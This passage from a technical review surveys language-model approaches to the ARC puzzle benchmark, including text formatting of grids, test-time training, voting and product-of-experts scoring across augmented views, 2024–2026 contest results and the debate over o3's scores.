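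A count of wrong cells doesn't capture some of these differences. Among incorrect answers with the correct grid size, those from people and those from the study's two language-model solvers both differed from the correct grid in about 19% of cells on average. But the human and machine answers differed from each other in about 25% of cells, so people and the models made different mistakes.

### Grids as text

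The first language models tested on ARC did far worse than people. Their scores are now of historical interest, because a solver that Land built from later models reached 94.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 in early 2026. The early experiments still show how much a score can depend on how a puzzle is written down.

Researchers typically gave a model the demonstration pairs as rows of digits, followed by the test input, and let it continue the text with an output grid. This is transduction, since the model writes no program. Formatting affected the results because language models read text in chunks called tokens. A model may treat "00" as one token in one place and as two in another, so cells in the same column no longer line up. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) found that consistent tokenization improved results, and reported up to 85 solved tasks with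 models from the GPT-3 family and Google's PaLM.

The same experiments included a version of colour permutation that replaced the ten digits with randomly chosen tokens. The best model's score fell from 85 tasks to about 44, so part of the higher score depended on the digits being familiar. The model could still find some patterns in symbols it had no reason to associate with grids.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee compared several models on the 800 public tasks. The table gives the number solved with one answer and then with three, where the extra answers came from rotated and transposed copies of the puzzle. (Transposing a grid swaps its rows and columns.)

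| Model | Training tasks (of 400) | Evaluation tasks (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie | 1, then 8 | 2, then 2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 18, then 37 | 5, then 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22, then 40 | 4, then 13 |
| GPT-4 | 59, then 85 | 15, then 32 |

GPT-4 solved 21% of the training tasks and 8% of the evaluation tasks when allowed three answers. Altered copies can help because a model receives a grid as text, row by row. In a grid ten cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are ten cells apart in the text, but transposing the grid puts them next to each other. The models also got three guesses instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate this benefit. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee didn't report a test with three different guesses at the unaltered puzzle.

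They also found that GPT-4 and their guided program search solved rather different training tasks. Together the two solved 129, compared with 85 and 70 separately. On the evaluation tasks, though, adding both to icecuber raised the total only from 160 to 161.

Researchers also changed the puzzles or their descriptions to find out why the models failed. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023), GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 particularly simple ARC tasks written as text. The paper also introduced 1D-ARC, a set of puzzles whose grids are single rows. A rule might move a block of coloured cells one place to the right. GPT-4 did better on these, which suggests that some of its trouble with ordinary ARC tasks came from tracking vertical relations between cells when the grid was written as a line of text.

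The other change was to describe objects instead of listing cells. Here is pair 2 of the falling puzzle in both forms:

```
             input                       output

as cells     2 0 0                       0 0 0
             0 0 5                       0 0 0
             0 0 0                       2 0 5

as objects   colour 2: row 1, column 1   colour 2: row 3, column 1
             colour 5: row 2, column 3   colour 5: row 3, column 3
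```

In the object version, the rule changes every row number to 3 and leaves the colours and column numbers the same. *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that GPT-4's score on the 50 ARC tasks rose from 13 to 23 with descriptions of this general kind. With such descriptions, its score on 1D-ARC was nearly perfect.

However, a separate program found the objects, a task that ARC leaves to the solver. Recognising objects is one of the core-knowledge abilities the test assumes, and it can be hard because two touching blocks may count as one object in one puzzle and as two in another. *Hypothesis Search* (2023) likewise observed that language models could easily suggest reasonable rules for many tasks once the grids had been divided into useful shapes, but that it is hard to find a representation that works for ARC tasks in general. The higher score therefore measures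 GPT-4's performance with that help, not its ability to solve the original puzzles alone.

*Hypothesis Search* also raised the possibility that models had memorised answers. The public ARC tasks had been online since 2019, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company could rule out contamination. Even if contamination occurred, it did not give GPT-4 high scores. Scores dropped with random symbols and rose with object descriptions, which shows that early results depended heavily on presentation, even when the underlying rule stayed the same.

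## Training on altered copies of the test puzzle, 2023 to 2024

The language models in those early experiments kept the same weights, the numbers that determine a network's output, from one puzzle to the next. In 2023 Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, competing as MindsAI, began to train their model during the test on material made from the puzzle it was about to answer. Chollet and colleagues credit them with introducing this method, called test-time training, to ARC. By the end of 2024, teams using it had the two highest scores in the ARC contest.

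The idea is older than ARC. Akyürek and colleagues trace it to 1992 research that refitted a model to the data closest to each new case. In 2020, Yu Sun and colleagues used it to help image classifiers handle unfamiliar kinds of images. A new image has no label, so the classifier must train on a substitute task, such as filling in hidden parts of the image. An ARC puzzle provides better training data because it includes solved examples.

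### Pretend tests

For each puzzle, a typical solver goes through five steps:

1. Take one demonstration pair out of the puzzle and treat it as a pretend test, with the other pairs as its demonstrations. Do this for each pair in turn.
2. Make many altered copies of the resulting small puzzles.
3. Train the model on the copies, so that it gets better at predicting the pretend tests' outputs.
4. Give the trained model the whole puzzle, with all its demonstration pairs, and let it answer the real test input.
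5. Restore the original weights and go on to the next puzzle.

Here is the falling puzzle with pair 2 held out, next to one altered copy. The copy has new colours and is upside down, so its cells rise to the top.

```
                small puzzle           altered copy
                input      output      input      output

pair 1          0 3 0      0 0 0       0 0 0      0 8 0
                0 0 0      0 0 0       0 0 0      0 0 0
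                0 0 0      0 3 0       0 8 0      0 0 0

pair 3          0 0 0      0 0 0       0 6 0      1 6 0
                4 0 0      0 0 0       1 0 0      0 0 0
                0 1 0      4 1 0       0 0 0      0 0 0

pretend test    2 0 0      0 0 0       0 0 0      9 0 3
(was pair 2)    0 0 5      0 0 0       0 0 3      0 0 0
                0 0 0      2 0 5       9 0 0      0 0 0
```

Any of the three pairs can be the pretend test, and the other two can stand in either order, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 small puzzles. Rotating and reflecting them gives 48. The three pairs use five colours besides the background, so with the background fixed there are 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 15,120 ways to recolour them. That makes 48 × 15,120 = 725,760 different training examples. A solver needs only a small sample of these. Akyürek and colleagues use at most 250 examples per puzzle, while Li and colleagues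 make ten altered copies for each pretend test, or 30 for a puzzle with three pairs.

Puzzles with only two pairs are less suitable because holding one out leaves a single demonstration. A single demonstration often fits several rules, as pair 1 of the falling puzzle does.

The method needs no hidden answers, so it also works on fully private puzzles. However, Akyürek and colleagues used 80 public evaluation tasks with known answers to help choose settings such as the learning rate, and they acknowledge that this may have biased their results.

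### The objective and the adapter

Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to minimise this quantity:

*L*(θ) = − Σ log P( *t*(*y*ⱼ) | *t*(*D*₋ⱼ), *t*(*x*ⱼ) ; θ )

Here *x*ⱼ and *y*ⱼ are the input and output of the held-out pair, *D*₋ⱼ is the set of remaining demonstration pairs, and *t* is an alteration applied to every grid. The sum runs over all the training examples, and P is the probability that the model gives to the correct output. An example adds almost nothing to the total when P is close to 1 and a lot when P is close to 0. In the version that worked best for Akyürek and colleagues, the model is also trained to predict the outputs of the demonstrations from the second one onward.

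A large model has billions of weights, and changing all of them for every puzzle takes a lot of computation. Akyürek and colleagues and Li and colleagues instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of the network multiplies its input by a large table of weights, *W*. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds a correction *BA*, the product of two much smaller tables. If *W* has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. At rank 128, which Akyürek and colleagues used, *B* is 2,048 × 128 and *A* is 128 × 2,048, so together they contain about 0.5 million. These two tables are called the adapter, and removing them restores the original model.

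Training goes through 250 examples twice, two at a time, which makes 250 small updates to the adapter. Akyürek and colleagues took about 12 hours to train and answer 100 puzzles on one A100 graphics processor, or about seven minutes each.

### The MindsAI method

Cole and Osman describe their approach in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*. An early version won the 2023 ARCathon, a successor to the first ARC contest, and the team's score on the private tasks was 33% at the end of that year. Unlike the LoRA users, they update all the model's weights. They chose this for simplicity and reliability, and note that lighter methods might also work.

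They give two reasons why training during the test should help. The first is that a model may start from the wrong idea. In one example, the right answer is the colour of the line that crosses no other line, but the first demonstrations also fit "the thinnest line". A model that has settled on thickness may overlook the crossings, and training on the other pairs can correct this.

Another reason to train on altered copies of the test puzzle is precision. A model can have the right rule and still get a cell or two wrong, which scores zero. It writes a grid cell by cell, so the probability of getting the whole grid right is the product of the probabilities for each cell. If each cell in a 10×10 grid has a 99% chance of being right, the whole grid has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per cell, the chance rises to 90%. A little practice on one puzzle can therefore make a big difference even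 if the model learns nothing new about the rule.

Cole and Osman measured the gains on the 100 private tasks, within two hours on a P100, an older graphics processor. "Voting" in the table means a vote across altered copies of the puzzle.

| Model | Neither | Voting only | Training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base size, all training data | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Small, about 10% of the data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
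| Large, about 10% of the data | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Test-time training tripled the base model's score, from 13% to 39%, but added only 7 points for the small model and 8 for the large one. Size is unlikely to explain these modest gains, since one of these models is smaller than the base model and the other is larger. The more obvious difference is that the base model had already seen about ten times as much training data, much of it ARC-style puzzles. Cole and Osman conclude that extensive practice of this kind is indispensable. They suggest that a model learns from it that each example consists of an input and an output, and also learns to prefer simple rules and check them across examples. The model can then use the 250 or so updates during a test to learn the puzzle's own rule.

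The table doesn't report results for training without voting, so training could have produced part of the increase from 13% to 39% by making the votes more reliable.

### Removing one part at a time

Akyürek and colleagues first trained Llama 3, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights, on generated ARC-style puzzles. The model then solved 18.3% of the 400 public evaluation tasks. With test-time training and voting, it solved 47.1%.

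To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed them one at a time. These experiments used a smaller model with 1 billion weights and 80 of the public evaluation tasks, 20 from each of four levels of difficulty. (The paper gives some of these results as percentages, but the drops it reports only make sense as numbers of tasks.)

| Version | Tasks solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
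| Full method | 29 |
| No practice on demonstration outputs | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Single pairs without demonstrations | 18 |
| No alterations | 13 |

Removing the alterations caused the largest drop, 16 tasks, but it also shrank the training set. Without them, the falling puzzle provides six examples. If the model still made two passes, it would receive 6 updates, compared with up to 250 in the full method. The drop could be due to less variety, less training or both. Repeating the six unaltered examples until the number of updates matched would have separated the two effects.

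In the version without demonstrations, the model sees one input grid and learns to produce its output. It gets no practice at what the test requires, which is to read some demonstrations and apply their rule to another grid. Altered copies can also contradict each other in this format. Take pair 3 of the falling puzzle, reflect it across the diagonal that runs from bottom left to top right, and exchange colours 4 and 1. The input stays the same, but the cells now slide left:

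```
input      original output    altered copy's output

0 0 0      0 0 0              0 0 0
4 0 0      0 0 0              4 0 0
0 1 0      4 1 0              1 0 0
```

The model needs demonstrations to determine which rule applies. *TraceViT* (2026), which trains on single pairs, avoids this need by giving every altered copy its own label.

A shared adapter solved 22 tasks, while separate adapters solved 29. Akyürek and colleagues think that updates for different puzzles conflict because all the puzzles have the same format. But they found that a shared adapter did better on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly language-based tasks. Written instructions distinguish those tasks, and practice on one can help with another.

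The smallest difference in the table, 29 against 26, could easily be due to chance, because the sampling error on a score of 29 out of 80 is about four tasks.

BIG-Bench Hard tasks can't be rotated or recoloured, and the copies used for test-time training differed only in the order of the examples. With ten solved examples per task, this training raised the average score from 50.5% to 57.8%. Without reordering, the score was still 55.7%, but training on single pairs with no demonstrations gave 51.5%, hardly better than no training. Holding out examples therefore helps somewhat even without geometric alterations. The benefit was uneven, and accuracy on one task, evaluating true-or-false expressions, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

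Akyürek and colleagues also applied their procedure to Li and colleagues' transduction model, which then solved 53.0% of the public evaluation tasks. It solved 73.5% of the tasks that Li and colleagues' program-writing model could solve, up from 42.2% before. Akyürek and colleagues take this as a sign that training helps a model learn the systematic patterns that programs capture. Some increase was to be expected anyway, because the model was solving more tasks overall.

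### Separating training from voting

Only Li and colleagues measured test-time training and voting both separately and together. For test-time training, they treated each demonstration pair in the 400 public evaluation tasks as a pretend test and made ten altered copies, about 12,000 puzzles in total. They added 5,000 examples from RE-ARC, Hodel's programs for the public training tasks, and 5,000 of their own generated puzzles, guessing that these would keep the model from specialising too much. They trained the model on all of these puzzles together, about 22,000, with one adapter for the whole test.

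| | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| Without test-time training | 29.1% | 35.3% |
| With test-time training | 39.3% | 43.0% |

Training alone added 10 points and voting alone added 6, but together they added only 14 because they partly fix the same errors. The trained model probably already answers different views of a puzzle more consistently, which leaves fewer errors for voting to correct.

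The 10 points are the cleanest estimate of what the training contributes, but Li and colleagues report no run that trained on the extra 10,000 puzzles alone, so the effect of those puzzles is uncertain. It is probably small, because the model had already learned from about 400,000 puzzles of the same kinds. A single adapter trained on all 400 tasks can also learn which kinds of rule are common in the test, an advantage that a solver receiving the puzzles one at a time would not have.

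The gain is also specific to this recipe. Akyürek and colleagues scored 53.0% with the same model that Li and colleagues used to score 43.0%, but Akyürek's group changed several things at once, including using separate adapters, more kinds of alteration and a more elaborate vote.

None of these experiments rules out that the model mainly benefits from a reminder of what ARC puzzles look like. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) trains a fresh adapter on each puzzle's demonstrations, as Akyürek and colleagues do, and then repeats the procedure with wrong outputs in the demonstrations. The gain disappears, so practice with the format isn't enough. But the wrong outputs might also hurt performance, so training on correct pairs from a different puzzle would be a fairer comparison.

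### The 2024 contest

ARC Prize 2024 ran from June to November and attracted 1,430 teams. Entries had 12 hours to solve the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 on a single P100 without internet access. That allowed about seven minutes per puzzle, the same time Akyürek and colleagues needed on a much faster processor. Li and colleagues had to leave out test-time training to stay within these limits.

ARC Prize (2024) lists these results:

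| Team | Score | Note |
|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | Ineligible, because the team did not publish its code |
| the ARChitects | 53.5% | Winner |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | Second place |
| alijs | 40% | Third place |

Cole and Osman's paper gives a score of 58% for a version of the MindsAI system. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann won with a system that combined test-time training with a way of choosing answers that agree across views of the puzzle. Barbadillo used test-time training on a much smaller model, together with program search. The alijs entry relied on brute-force program search, as icecuber had in 2020. Nobody reached the 85% needed for the $600,000 grand prize.

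Chollet and colleagues interpreted these results as a failure of models with fixed weights. They wrote that no system that predicts grids directly had scored above 11% without test-time training, but the reduced version of Li and colleagues' transduction model scored 18% on the private tasks without it. The gap between 18% and 53.5% is still large, though the systems also differed in their models, training data and voting.

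A separate leaderboard allowed internet access and up to $10,000 of model use per entry, about a thousand times the contest's computing budget. Jeremy Berman came first there with 53.6% on the semi-private tasks, using the commercial model Claude 3.5 Sonnet without updating its weights. A joint entry that combined Akyürek and colleagues' training with Li and colleagues' models came second with 47.5%. It had scored 62.8% on the public evaluation tasks, slightly above the average person's 60.2%. The 15-point gap between the entry's public and semi-private scores exceeds the 10 points that ARC Prize tolerates, so the public score probably overstates how well the system handles new puzzles.

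### Use in 2025 and 2026

The leading contest entries still relied on test-time training in 2025, when the contest moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner, NVARC, scored 24.03%, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) attributes the top three results to progress in test-time training and in combining models. NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 system and added many synthetic puzzles.

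Researchers also applied the method to other kinds of network. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats the grids as images and trains a vision model on altered copies of each test puzzle, and *TraceViT* reuses the procedure. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) compares several ways of updating a very small network, including full updates and adapters. Shakhvalieva and colleagues include the test puzzles' demonstration pairs in the main training run, so they do no separate training during the test.

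In the 2026 contest, systems descended from NVARC improved but fell far behind the leaders. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports an average of 31.72% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 over 22 runs with a further-trained NVARC model. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, combined NVARC with a program search that uses no neural network and reached 31.53%. Frieder's entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), scored 87.22% with agents that write and test a program for each puzzle. For the games of ARC-AGI-3, Frieder trained no weights on the test material, and the agents learned by trying actions and keeping notes in files.

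## Choosing answers by agreement across altered copies, 2024 to 2026

Altered copies of a puzzle are also useful after training. A solver can run the model on several copies, convert each answer back to the puzzle's original form, and submit the most common grids. Here is how this might work for the falling puzzle, where the correct bottom row is 8 7 6.

```
view              prediction    alteration undone

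unaltered         0 0 0         0 0 0
                  0 0 0         0 0 0
                  8 7 6         8 7 6

quarter turn      8 0 0         0 0 0
clockwise         7 0 0         0 0 0
                  6 0 0         8 7 6

upside down       8 7 6         0 0 0
                  0 0 0         0 0 0
                  0 0 0         8 7 6

mirror image      0 0 0         0 0 0
                  6 0 0         0 0 6
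                  0 7 8         8 7 0
```

In the mirrored copy, the model moved the 6 down one row instead of two. The correct grid gets three votes and the incorrect grid gets one. The solver can submit both under pass@2, which allows two attempts.

### Two ways of voting

Cole and Osman of MindsAI call their version AIRV, for "augment, inference, reverse augmentation and vote". Their paper *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* points out that different altered copies of a task can lead to the same answer grid, and that these duplicates make a vote possible. Beam search, a common way of getting several answers from a model, keeps the most probable partial grids at each step and returns each finished grid only once, so it produces no duplicates to count.

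The base model gained 8 points on the private tasks with AIRV. But Cole and Osman list beam search only for the runs with voting, so beam search may account for part of the gain.

Akyürek and colleagues use six versions of each puzzle: the original, two rotations and three flips. The model reads each version with the demonstration pairs in two different orders, which produces 12 predictions in total. The solver then picks three grids for each version. Because each version has only two predictions, the solver creates the missing grids by combining them row by row and column by column. It then counts the chosen grids across all versions and submits the two most common, breaking ties in favor of grids from the original puzzle.

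In Akyürek and colleagues' experiments on 80 test puzzles, this vote scored much higher than answers from any single version of the puzzle. It also beat a single count of all the predictions and came close to the score of a perfect chooser given the same predictions. Their gain on the full public evaluation set comes from both the vote and test-time training, so the clearest measurement of voting alone is still the 4 to 6 points that Li and colleagues found.

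### Many ways to be wrong

Cole and Osman argue that the most common grid is likely to be right because a puzzle has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones, and a reasonably good model's mistakes tend to be spread among them.

Suppose that each of eight views has an independent 30% chance of producing the right grid, and that all the wrong grids are different. Two right predictions are then enough to win the vote, and the chance of getting at least two is

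1 − 0.7⁸ − 8 × 0.3 × 0.7⁷ ≈ 74%.

A model that is wrong 70% of the time would thus give the right answer on about three-quarters of puzzles. Real gains are much smaller because views are not independent. A puzzle that is hard in one orientation is usually hard in the others, and the model can repeat the same mistake.

### Searching for candidates

Voting counts only the grid that the model produces from each view, not the probabilities it assigns to that grid and its alternatives. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest, used those probabilities both to find candidate grids and to choose between them.

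Franzen and colleagues cut their model's vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64, with one token for each cell. Their depth-first search builds a grid cell by cell, multiplying the cells' probabilities, and abandons the grid as soon as the product falls below a cut-off *T*. It then goes back to the last open choice and tries another value.

For example, if the cut-off is 9% and the model gives the first cell a 95% chance of being 0 and a 5% chance of being 8, the search drops the 8 immediately. If a later cell has a 70% chance of being 6 and a 30% chance of being 0, both branches survive, at 66.5% and 28.5%. If the less probable branch then takes another value with a 30% chance, it falls to 8.55% and the search drops it. Adding cells can never raise a branch's probability, so the search finds every grid above the cut-off.

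The probabilities of all possible grids add up to at most 1, so a single view can have no more than 11 grids above 9%. The solver searches 16 views, using each of the eight orientations twice with random colours and pair order. After merging duplicates, it averaged 9.3 candidates per task. The right grid was among them for 76.0% of the 400 public evaluation tasks.

### A product of experts

The most probable grid in one view is often wrong. A language model writes a grid from the top left and can't revise what it has written, yet the first cell may depend on something that only becomes clear further down. After an early mistake, the model may give high probabilities to later cells that fit the mistake. In a rotated view it starts from a different corner, so it may give the same wrong grid a low probability.

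Franzen and colleagues therefore score each candidate *s* for a puzzle *p* under all the alterations φ₁, …, φₘ:

score(*s*) = P̂(φ₁(*s*) | φ₁(*p*)) × … × P̂(φₘ(*s*) | φₘ(*p*)).

P̂ is the model's estimate of the probability. The method is called a product of experts, and the "experts" are one model given different views. The solver supplies the altered candidate and reads off the probability the model assigns to each token, so the model doesn't have to generate anything at this stage. Taking the *m*th root of the product gives the geometric mean, which ranks the candidates in the same order.

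Here are two invented candidates and three views:

| Candidate | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Average | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.00225 | 0.131 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.293 | 0.0128 | 0.234 |

Averaging the probabilities puts A ahead because one view gives it a very high probability, but multiplying them puts B ahead by a factor of nearly six because two views give A a low probability.

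An ordinary vote would also choose B if it is the most probable grid in views 2 and 3. But the product can find the right grid even when no view ranks it first. Suppose the right grid has a probability of 0.4 in each of three views. In each view, a different wrong grid has a probability of 0.5, and the other two wrong grids have 0.01 each. The right grid gets no votes, but its product is 0.064, compared with 0.00005 for each wrong one. The depth-first search matters because it keeps second choices that a solver taking only the top grid from each view would miss.

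Multiplying probabilities across views can rule out a correct answer because of a very low probability in just one view. A grid with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 has a product of 0.00081, so it loses to a grid with 0.1 in all three views, which has a product of 0.001.

Franzen and colleagues support the method with a theorem known from earlier work by Geoffrey Hinton:

KL(P ‖ P̄) = average of KL(P ‖ P̂ⱼ) + log *Z*.

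KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a prediction is from the true probabilities P. If only one grid is right, KL is minus the logarithm of that grid's predicted probability. P̂ⱼ is the prediction from view *j*, and P̄ is the geometric mean of the predictions from all the views, rescaled to add up to 1. *Z* is the sum before rescaling. It equals 1 when all the views agree and is smaller when they don't, so log *Z* is never positive. By this measure, the combined prediction is at least as good as the views are on average, and it improves on them more when they disagree. If no other grid has a nonzero probability in all three views of the example, *Z* is 0.131 + 0.234 = 0.365, and rescaling gives A 36% and B 64%.

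The theorem doesn't guarantee that the right grid comes first. If A were right, the product would still choose B. The ordinary average is also at least as good as the average view by this measure, so the case for preferring the product to it rests on experiments rather than the theorem.

### What each part added

The table shows two models' scores on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 as Franzen and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time.

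| Version | Llama, 3 billion weights | NeMo-Minitron, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, two samples | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| With test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| With one sample from each of 16 views | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| With product scoring | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| With depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

For the larger model, the three steps after test-time training added 27 points, about as much as test-time training did. Of those, 18 points came from drawing samples from 16 views of the puzzle and submitting the two with the highest probability. That step also raised the number of samples from two to 16. A run with 16 samples of the unaltered puzzle would show how much of the gain came from the extra samples.

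The comparison of scoring rules is more controlled, because every rule was applied to the same candidates. Ranking candidates by their highest probability in any view solved 63.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.6% for the average, 68.8% for the lowest, and 71.6% for the product. The correct grid was among the candidates for 76.0% of the tasks, so ranking by the product solved about 94% of the tasks where a correct answer was available.

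Finding more candidates hardly raised the final score. With a cut-off of 0.5% instead of 9%, the search found the right grid for 83.5% of the tasks, but it also returned about 85 candidates per task. The final score rose only to 71.8%, while the search time grew from about 10 hours to 81. Drawing four random samples from each view took about 40 hours and gave a score of 70.8%.

The final score of 71.6% is above the average person's score on the same tasks and well above the contest version's, but that version was tested on harder private tasks with tighter computing limits. Franzen and colleagues trained only on new examples of the 400 public training puzzles, to avoid practising on puzzles that resemble the evaluation tasks. With the same settings, their system also solved 73.3% of ConceptARC.

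Solving all 400 tasks took about 21 hours on one consumer graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090. At an assumed rent of 36 cents an hour, that is about 2 cents per task, compared with $17 for OpenAI's o3, which scored 82.8%. The 2 cents don't include the initial training, which took 98 hours on a more powerful processor.

The scoring was more reliable on Sudoku than on ARC. The smaller model, retrained on 128,000 Sudoku puzzles, solved 53% of 1,000 new ones, and whenever the search found the right solution, scoring by the product selected it. Sudoku has the same rules every time, so a model can learn to recognise a faulty grid. In an ARC puzzle, the model has to infer the rule that determines whether a grid is right, and it may infer the wrong one.

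### When the views share an error

A wrong rule can survive rotation and recolouring just as well as the right one. The demonstrations of the falling puzzle leave open what happens when two coloured cells share a column. Suppose the test input has such a column, and the intended rule is that cells pile up:

```
test input    intended answer    wrong answer

0 6 0         0 0 0              0 0 0
0 7 0         0 6 0              0 0 0
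0 0 0         0 7 0              0 7 0
```

A model that makes the 6 disappear here will probably do the same when the cells slide left or rise to the top, in which case all the views agree on the wrong grid. A vote or a product can filter out errors that depend on a puzzle's orientation, colours or order of pairs, but it cannot detect an error that stays the same in every view. In the theorem, complete agreement between views means *Z* = 1, and combining them gains nothing.

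The second guess gives some protection when wrong predictions agree. If each of the eight views again has a 30% chance of being right, but all the wrong predictions are the same grid, the right grid wins the vote only 6% of the time. It still appears at least once 94% of the time, and because it has only one competitor, it would then get one of the two guesses.

Views can also fail because the model has not been trained to handle their format. In *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge*, Talley, Adekunle and colleagues (2026) typically used 40 to 80 views per task with a model of about 20 million weights. They reported that adding product scoring lowered accuracy from 21.7% to 0% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, and from 96.1% to 23.8% on the public training tasks. For this test they combined predictions from grids written row by row and column by column, but they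 had trained the model mostly on rows. They attribute the drop to the unfamiliar format. Product scoring is especially vulnerable to this problem because one useless view can outweigh several good ones. Franzen and colleagues, by contrast, used the same kinds of alteration for training and scoring.

These results call for caution. Talley and colleagues report identical percentages of valid and correct answers for every version of their own model, so either every valid grid was correct or the two figures measure the same thing. A software fault could also explain a fall to zero.

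Other systems combine views successfully, and some use far more of them. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* takes a majority vote across 510 random views, which requires little computation compared with its test-time training, and some very small recursive networks vote across a thousand views. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language-model system that combines a candidate's probabilities across views, much as the ARChitects did.

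*Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) compares voting over reworded versions of a question with voting over the same number of answers to the original wording, a comparison missing from the ARChitects' results. The paper tests a small model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, on six sets of questions outside ARC. Voting over reworded versions raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points over a single answer. Voting over repeated answers to the original wording raised it by 0.9 points, so about half of the gain came from answering more than once.

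More disagreement between answers did not mean a larger gain. Spelling mistakes in the question made the answers differ more often than rewording did (on 37.8% of questions, against 27.4%), but voting over the misspelt versions added only 1.2 points. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that alterations help when they preserve the meaning, and they warn that a majority vote can amplify confident mistakes. Stronger models benefited less. On a multilingual test of 400 questions, rewording added 2.75 points for Haiku, 2 points for the stronger Sonnet and 0.25 points (one more correct answer) for Opus, the strongest of the three.

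## Reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, December 2024 to 2026

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that a preview of its reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The best score in that year's contest was MindsAI's 55.5%, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning, had scored about 5%.

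### The two o3 runs

The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Tokens, time and cost are for the semi-private tasks.

| | Cheaper run | Expensive run |
|---|---|---|
| Answers generated per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Semi-private score (100 tasks) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation score (400 tasks) | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
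| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |

Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per answer, so the extra computation went into more answers rather than longer reasoning. Melanie Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), understands the procedure as asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Increasing the number of answers from 6 to 1,024 roughly halved the errors on the semi-private set.

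Published costs for the cheaper run differ by a factor of ten because o3 had no public price at the time. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quoted $6,677 for the 400 public tasks, or $17 each. ARC Prize later recalculated the cost of the semi-private tasks using the prices of another model, o1-pro, and got about $200 each. It then used o3-pro's prices, which gave the $26 in the table. By any of these estimates, o3 cost more than a person, whom ARC Prize could pay about $5 per task.

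OpenAI did not explain how o3 worked. Chollet guessed that it searches among many possible chains of thought, with a second model judging which are promising. According to Mitchell, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI disagreed and thought o3 could be a single language model writing one token after another. Chollet regarded each chain of thought as a program written in words that combines familiar operations in a new way to suit the puzzle. He thought earlier language models could only retrieve ready-made programs of this kind. He called o3's result a genuine breakthrough but did not consider the model general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy tasks. Even the expensive run left about 9% of the public tasks unsolved.

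### Training on the public puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set (300 of the 400 puzzles) and gave no further details. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people watching the announcement could easily have thought that o3 took the test cold, with only a few sample items, as a person would. He wanted a score for the same model without the ARC training, and Chollet publicly agreed that this would have been the best comparison. Marcus also complained that the published graphs left out other results, including those of Akyürek and colleagues, which made the improvement over OpenAI's previous model, o1, look like a larger advance for the field than it was. He accepted that the test was run according to its rules.

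ARC Prize answers that the training set exists for this purpose. In the post that launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) compares the training puzzles to the symbols of school mathematics and the evaluation puzzles to equations, which a student can't solve just by memorising the symbols. Each puzzle has its own rule, so the 300 training puzzles don't contain the answers to the hidden ones.

Other systems give a rough idea of how much 300 puzzles could have contributed. Li and colleagues trained a much smaller model on about 400,000 generated puzzles and reached 43.0% on the public evaluation tasks, about half of o3's 82.8%. Practice alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of o3's score. It may still have taught the model the format and the kinds of rules that puzzle designers favor, but because the comparison is missing, nobody outside OpenAI can say how many points this added.

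The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did not settle the question. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI had not directly trained this version on ARC, but had also changed the underlying model, added image input, tuned the model for chat and reduced the computation it could use. Any of these differences could have lowered the score.

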